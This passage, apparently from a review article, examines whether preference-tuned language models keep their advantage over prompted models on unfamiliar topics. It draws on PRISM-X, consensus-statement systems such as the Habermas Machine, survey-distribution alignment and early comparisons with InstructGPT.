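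### The 2023 judgements

Kirk and colleagues collected the original PRISM data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. Two groups in the sample matched British and US census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers spread the remaining places across other regions, but the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

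Each participant first filled in a survey, briefly describing their values and writing instructions for how an imaginary AI should behave. The participant then opened a conversation, and up to four models answered the same message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two alternative answers from that model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Any two answers to the same message with different scores form a preference pair, so the data suits DPO.

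The unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel, and those about values leaned towards relationships, job hunting and religion. A model tuned on PRISM has therefore learned from everyday requests as well as from personal and divisive ones.

The preference-tuned model has also learned from people who disagreed with one another. In 40 cases, different participants rated exactly the same answer to exactly the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and gave it 71, 17 and 17. When a single participant received identical answers from two or more models, the scores differed by only about 6 points. Most of these matches involved greetings, so the sample is limited, but the gap between people is far too large to be explained by careless use of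 the slider. This is a reason to expect a model tuned to each individual to do much better than one tuned on everyone's judgements together.

### The people who came back

About 35% of the original participants, 530 people, returned in September 2025. They resembled the full group in age, gender and education. About half were women, 60% had a degree, and 42% were born in Britain or the United States.

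The returning participants used AI much more than before. The share who used it daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used a language model had fallen from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences had changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented what they wanted, although nearly half made some edits when invited to. Outdated preferences are therefore unlikely to explain much if a model built on the old data did badly.

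### The four models

The generic model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a short prompt to hold a conversation and keep its answers to about 50 words. The model with pooled tuning started from the same weights and received the same prompt. The only difference was that it was trained with ordinary DPO for one pass over the PRISM preference pairs.

Personalised tuning used a variant called P-DPO. Besides changing the model's weights, it learns ten "soft tokens" for each user, which are strings of numbers that the model receives alongside the text of the conversation. They work like a description of the person, but one that nobody can read. To keep the model from relying on them too heavily, P-DPO gives equal weight to two losses:

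$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generic}}$$

The first is the DPO loss when the model receives the identity of the person whose judgement it is trained on, and the second is the loss when it does not. The researchers tuned both models lightly, using a penalty $\beta$ of 0.5 and training a small set of added weights while leaving the original network fixed.

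The fourth competitor, prompting, combined four variants. The researchers used Llama-3.1-Instruct with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and gave it one of two prompts about the user. One listed demographic details such as age, education and employment. The other added the person's 2023 instructions and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their old conversations, including which answers they had chosen and rejected. The profile was therefore based on the same judgements used to train the tuned models, but the prompted model received this information as text. The researchers had not tried to optimise the prompts, so better ones might have improved the results.

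### What participants did

Each participant completed four trials, one in each domain. Three of the domains repeated the unguided, values and controversy categories of the training data. Only the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was unfamiliar, so all of PRISM-X's evidence about unfamiliar prompts comes from a quarter of the trials.

Each trial began with the participant writing an opening message. Four models answered, and their answers appeared in random order with nothing to identify the models. The participant picked the answer they liked most and the one that felt most personalised to them. They then had two minutes to talk to all four models at once, dividing their time however they wished. Afterwards they ranked the models by preference and by how personalised each one felt, and rated each on scales from 0 to 100.

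Finally, participants bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. The rules followed a standard method in economics for getting honest valuations. The system would draw one model at random and compare the participant's bid for it with a cost price they didn't know. If the bid was at or above that price, the participant would buy the subscription and pay the cost price rather than the amount bid. Bidding too low therefore risked missing a worthwhile purchase, and bidding too high risked paying more than the subscription was worth. No subscriptions were on sale, as participants learned in the debriefing, so the bids are weaker evidence of what people would pay than of which models they valued more.

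The opening choice is the cleaner comparison because all four models answer the same message. Later judgements are closer to ordinary use, but they also reflect what the participant went on to say to each model, and a better first answer may have led to a better conversation.

Participants' judgements were noisy. Although 71% said they could tell the models apart, participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of trials. Technical errors affected 6.7% of conversations, and the model with pooled tuning had the most. An error on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points out of 100. The researchers dropped the five trials in which all four models failed at the start, and adjusted for errors in their regressions. Without that adjustment, the odds ratio for pooled tuning in the ranking of best models would have been 1.50 instead of 1.60, so the adjustment increases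 the estimated advantage, but the advantage doesn't depend on it.

### Results across all four domains

The tuned models won on every measure of preference. The figures in the table compare each model with the generic one, except in the first row.

| Measure | Personalised tuning | Pooled tuning | Generic model | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
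| Favourite opening answer, odds ratio | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ranked best after conversation, odds ratio | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating out of 100, difference | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly bid, difference | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

In the complete rankings, the model with personalised tuning beat prompting 65% of the time and the generic model 59% of the time, each one percentage point more than the model with pooled tuning. Part of the tuned models' lead over prompting is due to prompting doing worse than the generic model, which had no information about the user. For the ranking of best models, pooled tuning's odds ratio against prompting is 1.60/0.80, or 2.0. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that comes from prompting doing worse than the generic model.

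Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how much people disagreed in 2023. The personalised model beat the pooled one in 51% of pairings, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%. Its average rating was 1.5 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. Most of the models' gains from PRISM seem to have come from preferences that participants shared. Alternatively, as the researchers suggest, returning participants may have talked about the same things in the same way as before, so that the pooled model already suited them.

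The tuned models also wrote longer answers, and this explains a good part of their advantage.

### How the analysis handles an unfamiliar domain

To find out whether the advantage changed on emotional topics, the researchers used a conditional logit, a regression for choices among several options. In simplified form, the probability that a participant picks model $j$ in trial $k$ is

$$P(j \mid k) = \frac{e^{v_{jk}}}{\sum_m e^{v_{mk}}}, \qquad v_{jk} = \alpha_j + \gamma_j U_k + \delta E_{jk}$$

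Here $v_{jk}$ measures the model's appeal in that trial, and the sum runs over all four models. $U_k$ is 1 in the emotional domain and 0 elsewhere, and $E_{jk}$ is 1 if the model failed to answer. For the generic model, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fixed at zero, so the other models' values measure their appeal relative to it.

Anything that affects all four models equally adds the same amount to every $v$ in the trial and cancels out. For example, if people are kinder to chatbots when talking about their feelings, the odds ratios won't change. The regression detects a difference between domains only if one model gains or loses more than another.

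As in the two-model regression described earlier, $e^{\alpha_j}$ is model $j$'s odds ratio against the generic model in the familiar domains, and $e^{\gamma_j}$ is the factor that multiplies this ratio in the unfamiliar domain. The table gives both, with 95% intervals for $e^{\gamma_j}$.

| Model | Opening choice: familiar | Opening choice: emotional factor | Ranked best: familiar | Ranked best: emotional factor |
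|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tuning | 1.35 | 0.88 (0.66–1.16) | 1.62 | 0.96 (0.72–1.28) |
| Personalised tuning | 1.47 | 0.98 (0.75–1.28) | 1.74 | 0.90 (0.68–1.20) |
| Prompting | 0.85 | 0.80 (0.58–1.10) | 0.80 | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |

All six intervals include 1, so none of these changes is statistically significant. For pooled tuning, the estimated odds ratio for being ranked best falls from 1.62 in the familiar domains to 1.56 (1.62 × 0.96) in the emotional domain. For personalised tuning, it falls from 1.74 to 1.57. The corresponding interactions for ratings and subscription bids were not significant either.

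### The lead over prompting

The published tables compare everything with the generic model, but dividing one odds ratio by another gives the comparison between tuning and prompting. For pooled tuning and the ranking of best models, the lead in the familiar domains is 1.62/0.80, or 2.03. In the emotional domain, both odds ratios first have to be multiplied by their factors:

$$\frac{1.62 \times 0.96}{0.80 \times 1.04} \approx 1.87$$

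If only these two models had been on offer, that would mean the tuned model's win rate fell from about 67% to 65%. For the opening choices, the figure rose instead, from 1.59 to 1.75. For ratings and bids, the lead is the difference between the two models' scores.

| Lead over prompting | Pooled tuning: familiar | Pooled tuning: emotional | Personalised tuning: familiar | Personalised tuning: emotional |
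|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice, odds ratio | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| Ranked best, odds ratio | 2.03 | 1.87 | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| Rating, points | 8.6 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| Weekly bid | $0.55 | $0.54 | $0.65 | $0.63 |

The tables give no intervals for these point estimates, but their precision can be roughly estimated. The emotional trials are a quarter of the total, so their standard errors should be about twice those for the whole experiment. On that assumption, the interval for pooled tuning's emotional lead over prompting is about 1.4 to 2.5 for the ranking of best models and 1.3 to 2.3 for the opening choice. So people who talked about their emotional wellbeing preferred the tuned model to the prompted one.

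We can be less sure that they preferred it by as much as on familiar subjects. The lead in being ranked best changed by a factor of 0.92, with a rough interval of 0.65 to 1.3. Pooled tuning's lead fell most in the ratings, by nearly a third, because the prompted model's ratings rose more than the other models' did on emotional topics. If this comparison is about as precise as the ones in the tables, the change of −2.8 points has an interval from about −5.8 to 0.3, so it may be due to chance. Opening choices and bids show no sign of a loss.

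The pooled model's lead over the generic model is less certain at the first answer. In the emotional domain, the estimated odds ratio for the opening choice is 1.35 × 0.88 = 1.19, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.5 by the same rough method. After the conversation, it is 1.56, with an interval of about 1.2 to 2.0. Because the first interval includes 1, the opening choices alone are not enough to tell whether pooled tuning helped on emotional topics.

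### Why "no significant change" is not "no change"

PRISM-X concludes that the advantage of tuning "generalises across all conversation domains". This is reasonable if it means that the tuned models still led on the unfamiliar topic, but it would be too strong as a claim that their lead stayed the same size.

With few trials and noisy judgements, a significance test can miss a large change, so the interval is needed to show what sizes of change are plausible. For pooled tuning and the ranking of best models, the emotional factor could plausibly be as low as 0.72 or as high as 1.28. Multiplying the familiar-domain odds ratio of 1.62 by these limits gives 1.17 and 2.07, or win rates of 54% and 67% against the generic model, compared with 62% in the familiar domains. The experiment is therefore compatible with the tuned model losing about two thirds of its lead, and also with a sizeable gain.

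To show that two advantages are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand what range of changes they would consider unimportant, then find that the whole interval lies within it. If a developer were willing to ignore factors between 0.8 and 1.25, for example, none of the six intervals above would be narrow enough. PRISM-X had about 530 emotional trials and three times as many familiar ones, which was plenty to detect the overall advantage but not enough to measure a modest change in it.

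### Values and controversy

The researchers also ran a version of the regression with a separate factor for each domain and unguided conversation as the baseline. These are the results for the ranking of best models.

| Model | Unguided, odds ratio | Emotional factor | Values factor | Controversy factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tuning | 1.47 | 1.06 (0.75–1.49) | 1.16 (0.81–1.65) | 1.16 (0.82–1.65) |
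| Personalised tuning | 1.44 | 1.10 (0.78–1.54) | 1.29 (0.91–1.82) | 1.38 (0.98–1.94) |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.98 (0.66–1.45) | 1.00 (0.67–1.49) | 0.83 (0.55–1.26) |

The tuned models' emotional factors are above 1 here but were below 1 in the earlier table, although the emotional trials are the same. Pooled tuning's odds ratio on those trials is 1.56 in both versions, which is higher than in unguided conversation (1.47) but lower than on values and controversy (1.71 each). Whether its advantage seems to shrink or grow on the unfamiliar topic therefore depends on the familiar topics used for comparison. If unfamiliarity seriously reduced the advantage, one would expect the emotional domain to have the smallest lead of the four, but unguided conversation does.

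The tuned models didn't rank visibly worse on contested subjects either. Personalised tuning's estimated lead over the generic model was largest on controversy, with an odds ratio of 1.99, though the factor of 1.38 for controversy narrowly missed statistical significance. The tuned models' pooled lead over prompting rose from 1.75 in unguided conversation to 2.03 on values and 2.45 on controversy. A larger share of training data on these subjects can't easily explain the pattern, because PRISM's design called for two conversations of each kind from every participant.

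The opening choices offer much weaker support. For pooled tuning, the factors were 1.01 (0.72–1.43) on values and 1.09 (0.77–1.55) on controversy. For personalised tuning they were 1.18 (0.84–1.65) and 1.22 (0.87–1.72), and for prompting 0.88 (0.60–1.29) and 1.12 (0.76–1.64). Pooled tuning's lead over prompting was nearly the same on controversy (1.50) as in unguided conversation (1.54). If there is any extra advantage on divisive topics, it therefore developed after the first answer. Because the models had trained on this kind of conversation, the result does not show how they would do on a controversy unlike any in the data.

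### An unfamiliar domain that was not harder

All four models were rated higher on average in the emotional domain than in the familiar ones, so their generalisation gaps were negative. The generic model averaged about 58.3 points in the familiar domains and 61.0 in the emotional one. The corresponding averages were 62.9 and 64.7 for pooled tuning, 64.3 and 66.3 for personalised tuning, and 54.3 and 58.8 for prompting.

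The news articles in Karouzos and colleagues' summarisation tests had the opposite effect, lowering every model's score. People in PRISM-X may have found conversations about their own wellbeing more rewarding, or the models may have handled them better. The ratings don't show which. Either way, the emotional domain was outside the PRISM training pairs but wasn't difficult for the models, and a tuned model has fewer chances to fail there than in a domain where its answers are often bad. Meta's own tuning may also have helped, although the experiment didn't test this.

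### Which answers felt personalised

One set of judgements did change in the emotional domain. When participants picked the opening answer that felt most personalised to them, pooled tuning and prompting both did worse against the generic model on emotional topics than on familiar ones. Pooled tuning's odds ratio was 1.65 on familiar topics and was multiplied by 0.73 (0.55–0.96) on emotional ones. Prompting's was 0.89 on familiar topics and was multiplied by 0.68 (0.49–0.94) on emotional ones. Both intervals exclude 1. The factor for personalised tuning was 0.80, but its interval (0.61–1.04) includes 1.

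All three factors are below 1, and the simplest interpretation is that participants found the generic model's answers more personal when the subject was their own feelings. A possible reason is that almost any considerate reply to a message about a bad week refers to what the person has just said, even if the model knows nothing else about them. Prompting fell by a similar factor to pooled tuning, so pooled tuning kept its lead over prompting, which rose from about 1.85 to 1.99 in these conversations.

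After the conversation, the weakening was gone. For the model ranked as most personalised, the emotional factors were 0.96 for pooled tuning, 0.90 for personalised tuning and 1.03 for prompting, with wide intervals around 1. The researchers ran many interaction tests, so a few significant results would be expected by chance. Still, the two results at the opening turn are a reason to treat preferring a model and finding it personalised as separate findings.

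### How far the findings reach

The main weakness of PRISM-X as a test of unfamiliar subjects is that it includes only one, emotional wellbeing. That subject is also fairly close to PRISM's relationship conversations, since people probably like many of the same habits in answers about stress as in answers about relationships. A subject further from the training data, such as a legal dispute or a medical diagnosis, could give a different result. Participants also chose what to discuss within emotional wellbeing, which can include anything from poor sleep to a recent death, so an average over the whole domain may hide a failure on the most serious conversations.

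All the models were small and came from one family. An 8-billion-parameter model has more room for improvement than a leading commercial assistant, and it may be worse at using a long profile in its prompt. The experiment therefore supports a comparison between light tuning and unoptimised prompts on small open models, but it doesn't show which of the two a developer with a much stronger model should choose.

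The findings are also limited because the returning participants belonged to the group whose judgements had trained both tuned models. The emotional conversations therefore tested the models on a new subject, but with judges from the same group. A company that tunes a model on one group and offers it to another changes both the subject and the judges. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take part again, and those who did may be more interested in chatbots than the rest.

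Participants also had only two minutes per trial for four simultaneous conversations, with answers of around 50 words. That is enough time to notice whether an answer is warm, specific or evasive. Someone who relies on a model through weeks of grief or illness would learn other things, including whether its advice was good.

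## Experiments with held-out political and moral questions

PRISM-X had only one unfamiliar subject, so its result may depend on the choice of subject. Four years earlier, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could all accept, and kept whole topics out of the training questions to test it on them.

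### Holding out whole topics

Bakker and colleagues gave a language model 150 example questions and had it generate roughly 3,500 more. Filtering left 2,922 questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A random split into training and test questions would have put near-duplicates in both sets, and the model could have done well on the test by reusing what it had learned in training about people's preferences on the same issues.

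To avoid this, Bakker and colleagues turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, to divide the questions into 125 topics of about 23 questions each. They held out all 302 questions from 14 topics. From the other 111 topics, they used 2,320 questions for training and kept 300 for testing.

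Those 300 questions were also new to the model but covered familiar topics, so comparing them with the 302 held-out questions separates the effect of a new topic from that of a new question.

Clustering is easy, and nobody has to draw the boundaries between topics by hand. But embeddings capture the subject of a question better than the values it touches on. A question about taxing sugary drinks and one about taxing the rich could easily fall into different clusters, although people may argue about both in terms of fairness and how much the state should interfere. The arguments about a held-out topic may therefore be familiar from training, even though no training questions come from its cluster.

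### How the consensus system works

The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate consensus statements. Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A reward model then predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system returns the draft with the highest average:

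$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \{s_1,\dots,s_{16}\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(s, o_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of members, $o_i$ is the opinion that member $i$ wrote, and $\hat r$ is the predicted agreement. Besides the average, Bakker and colleagues tried other rules, including one based only on the least satisfied member. If four of five members would give a draft 6 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 1, its average is 5.0. A draft that all five would give 4.8 has a lower average but is much better for the dissenter.

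This is supervised fine-tuning followed by reranking. People's ratings determined which examples the statement-writing model was fine-tuned on, and the reward model only selects among finished drafts. This leaves less room than DPO would for the overoptimisation described earlier, because DPO would have trained the statement-writing model directly on people's comparisons.

The design also gives the reward model a good chance of working on new topics. The model has to predict whether someone who wrote a particular paragraph would accept a particular statement, which takes much the same skill for prisons as for taxes. It can do this without information about what British people think about prisons. The design also avoids the problem of divided opinion described earlier, where a pooled reward has to treat two opposing answers as equally good. Since this reward depends on each person's opinion,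 the same statement can score high for one member and low for another.

An ordinary chatbot asked about a new controversy usually doesn't have a paragraph from the user explaining where they stand, so good results from the consensus system don't show that a tuned chatbot would do equally well.

### Results on familiar and held-out topics

Participants preferred the full system's statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time, whether the prompts contained only instructions (zero-shot) or also included some worked examples (few-shot). The result on held-out topics was similar. The full system also outperformed the same fine-tuned model without reranking, so choosing among drafts improved on fine-tuning alone.

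Bakker and colleagues also compared the statements with the group members' own written opinions. The table gives the share of comparisons the system won.

| Opponent | Familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions, on average | 78% | 76% |
| The group's best-liked opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

People writing down their opinions aren't trying to please the whole group, so the 78% figure is weak evidence of how the system would do against someone who tried to. Still, people's opinions don't depend on which questions were in the training set. If the two sets of questions are otherwise alike, a lower win rate on held-out topics should mostly reflect the system's generalisation gap, not a change in its advantage over prompted models.

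The drop from 78% to 76% is small, but the drop from 65% to 59.5% removes more than a third of the system's lead over an even split and lowers the odds from 1.86 to 1.47. The larger drop could still be due to chance. With 300 independent comparisons on each side, for example, its 95% interval would run from about −2 to 13 points, which includes zero.

In another test, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. The system was therefore using what people wrote, rather than relying only on pleasant phrases that would suit any group.

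### How different the held-out questions were

Bakker and colleagues saw no apparent loss of the tuned system's advantage on the new topics. One strength of this evidence is that the same people judged the tuned and prompted statements side by side on each held-out question, so differences between groups can't explain why the tuned system did better.

The evidence that its lead stayed the same size is weaker. Bakker and colleagues tested the familiar and held-out questions in separate sessions with groups of different sizes, and group size affects the result. For example, the best of five opinions will tend to be better than the best of four, and so harder to beat. A larger group may also be harder to satisfy with one statement. Differences between the groups, rather than the topics, could explain some of the drop to 59.5%, or some hidden loss elsewhere.

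Apart from their topic, the held-out questions also resembled the training questions. All of them asked whether "we" should do something, and a language model wrote them all from the same examples. In both sets, the task was to read a few short opinions and write a paragraph that most of the group could accept. The experiment doesn't show how the models would do on an open-ended moral dilemma or an angry message about the news.

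All participants lived in the United Kingdom, so the judges came from the same population as the people who supplied the training ratings. PRISM-X had the same limitation.

The designers also removed questions likely to draw extremist views or discriminatory language, as Palomo Hernández (2025) points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a critique from democratic theory. There are good ethical reasons to do this in an experiment with volunteers, but it means that the held-out topics are new policy debates and that the most inflammatory subjects are missing from both sides of the comparison.

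### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, the same research programme produced a larger system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which keeps the 70-billion-parameter writer and adds a smaller reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on participants' rankings. Group members can also criticise the winning statement, and the system then revises it.

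The system now turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election under the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons between candidates. It previously averaged the scores, which assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems. The Schulze method also keeps nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

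Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the writer on data from 2,473 participants discussing 1,630 questions. They grouped the questions into 105 clusters and held out 12 topics. They report that their results generalised to these topics, but the main article gives no separate win rate for them.

The paper reports results for three successive cohorts of participants, the third of which may have discussed the held-out topics. The preregistration for one of the three experiments has "OOD generalization" in its title, and its place in the list suggests that it describes the third cohort. Participants in that cohort preferred the revised statement to the initial one 66% of the time, compared with 68% and 64% in the other two. Agreement within groups rose by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 and 9.3. If the third cohort did discuss the held-out topics, the process still worked on them, though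 perhaps slightly less well. These results don't compare a tuned model with a prompted one.

Tessler and colleagues also tested the Habermas Machine against stronger human competition than the 2022 system had faced. They trained some participants as mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Groups preferred the machine's statement in 56% of these comparisons. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

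In the most useful comparison between tuning and prompting, the system based on Chinchilla did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later review of the project, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reward model, which had learned from people's rankings in this particular task. They also report that when the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Preference data thus seems to have helped mainly by improving the choice among drafts.

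### Results on divisive questions

Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 discussions in the three main groups of participants. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a discussion group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split one scores zero. Discussions with the machine raised the score by about eight points on average. In the first of the three main groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. When other participants read one another's opinions without mediation, the score didn't change.

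The system achieved this while taking dissenters' views into account. In an analysis based on embeddings, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share of the group, and the weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. This matters for contested subjects because a model tuned to please people on average could learn to side with the majority.

But the increase in agreement may come from the procedure rather than the tuned model. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. A well-prompted model might produce the same effect.

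Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly is good evidence that the system works with a more representative group of people, but not that it works on new topics, because the researchers chose the nine questions from subjects that participants in the training set had rated as highly important. The wording was also familiar. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, a 2026 paper that uses the assembly's data, lists seven questions, on prisons, the minimum wage, the retirement age, asylum, the European Union, national pride and net zero, and all of them start with "Should".

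### Criticism and a rerun with another model

Much of the criticism since 2024 concerns what a vote for a consensus statement means. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined" because it rests on how participants ranked the statements rather than on direct discussion between them. Predicting which wording will rank highly is a different ability from helping people work through one another's reasons. Palomo Hernández objects that participants write and vote in private, and that the design treats agreement as the goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus.

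The finding that people preferred the statements still stands, but these objections limit what one can infer from it. On a contested subject, a statement may win because it resolves a disagreement or because it is vague enough for everybody to accept. Outside raters in the 2024 study found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which is evidence against vagueness. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Tessler and colleagues warn that in much larger groups, selecting for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

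A partial rerun suggests that the election helps only if the predictions behind it are good. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applied the Habermas Machine's method with Gemma 2 9B, a small open assistant model, and varied the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50. It scored the results by egalitarian perplexity, which measures how improbable a statement is from the point of view of the member it suits least, so lower scores are better. The average was 15.5 with either one candidate or fifty. A second scoring model gave 12.2 with one and 12.8 with fifty. A simpler method that keeps the best of several drafts scored better at every number of candidates.

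With one candidate there is nothing to vote on, so the simulated voting added nothing measurable in this test. Gemma had not been trained on participants' rankings, and its predicted votes may have been too inaccurate to help. But models did all the scoring, and people may not endorse a statement that a model rates as probable. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about the human result and no evidence about held-out topics.

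### From one survey topic to another

The consensus systems receive the opinions they need as part of the input. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) instead tested whether learning what people think about one subject improves a model's estimate of what they think about another. Jo used American opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center to train Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small assistant model, to predict the share of respondents who gave each answer to a multiple-choice question.

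One question asks what priority the government should give to more education spending, for the sake of future generations. About 54% of respondents said top priority, 34% said important but not top, 8% said lower priority and 4% said it should not be done. Jo measured the gap between such shares and the model's probabilities with the Wasserstein distance. One can think of each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the answers. The distance is the amount of sand that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. For $k$ ordered answers one step apart, it is

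$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \big|F_P(i) - F_Q(i)\big|$$

where $F_P(i)$ is the share of people who chose answer $i$ or an earlier one, and $F_Q(i)$ is the model's equivalent. Suppose a model gets the 54% right and puts all the rest on "important". Its distance from the survey is about 0.16. If it puts the rest on "should not be done", the distance is 0.76, because those answers are further from what people said. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would miss much of this difference. Researchers often divide by the largest possible distance, here 3, to compare questions with different numbers of answers.

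Jo first split 1,506 questions at random, so the test questions were new but their topics were not.

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| Before training, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Before training, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| After training, on unseen questions | 0.13 |

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more extreme without changing their order. The 0.11 figure comes from choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires already knowing the survey result, so no one could use this method on a new question. The trained model came close to 0.11 on questions it wasn't trained on.

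For the cross-topic test, Jo collected more survey data, trained a separate model on each of eight topics, and tested it on the others. The topics included religion, gender, politics, the environment and COVID-19. Training on one topic reduced the distance on another in all but one case. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology after training on technology. These subjects are closely related, and a question about religion may also be about gender or politics, so the topics are not fully separate. The same is true of k-means clusters.

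Some of the transfer between topics may have little to do with opinions. Using a single temperature for all questions adds no information about any topic, yet it cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. If the original model was too confident, training on any survey topic could teach it to spread its probabilities more evenly, which would also help on other topics. Comparing the cross-topic models with a temperature-adjusted baseline would show how much they learned beyond this spreading.

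Training on surveys also lowered the model's accuracy on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo sampled from a general-knowledge test. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over answer letters made the model worse at questions with one right answer.

### Matching a population and winning its votes

Even perfect transfer of survey answers wouldn't show that people prefer the model. On the education spending question, a model that matches the population says "top priority" 54% of the time and gives the other answers in proportion. It agrees with a randomly chosen person about 42% of the time ($0.54^2 + 0.34^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 0.42$). A model that always says "top priority" agrees with 54% of people. If people always favour a reply that agrees with them, this second model would win more votes, although its distance from the population is 0.62 and the matching model's is zero.

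Preference tuning tends to push a model towards the second kind of behaviour, because it shifts probability to the answers with the highest rewards. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes an often overlooked drawback of the usual post-training, which appears on tasks with many valid answers. This drawback matters to a developer who wants to simulate a survey, but one who wants users to prefer the assistant may not notice it.

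Instead of picking a multiple-choice answer, real assistants can explain both sides, ask what the user thinks or decline to choose. People may like such a reply even when it doesn't match their own view. Jo's results are therefore evidence that opinions on one subject contain information about opinions on others, but the survey data can't show whether a model can use that information to write replies people prefer.

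## How strong the prompted baseline is

In PRISM-X and the consensus experiments, the tuned systems beat prompted models, but better prompts might have changed the results. In several experiments, improving the prompt removed half or more of a tuned model's lead, and in a few it put the prompted model ahead.

### The first comparisons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) treated prompting as the simplest way to make a pretrained model behave like an assistant. Their prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before they had any tests to optimise it for. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, but the prompt still improved the models' scores on harmlessness. A prompt can therefore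 influence behaviour in situations its examples don't cover, just as tuning can.

Contractors seemed to like a model less when its prompt had only one example conversation. About 53% of the time, they preferred the model with the full prompt to a copy trained to behave as if the prompt were there. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits, because it may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and the model might then sound honest while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

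A few months later, OpenAI directly compared preference tuning with prompting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on people's example answers and rankings. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time (±4 points).

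To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for their two best prompts, and they used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. The odds in InstructGPT's favor fell from about 5.7 to 2.4, so two hours of work removed nearly half of its advantage on a logarithmic scale.

The 71% comes only from requests that probably favoured InstructGPT. They were written by customers who were absent from the training data but had been using earlier InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues say probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers found similar results with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, but left prompted GPT-3 out of that comparison because those requests were already designed to suit GPT-3.

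### URIAL: three examples and an instruction

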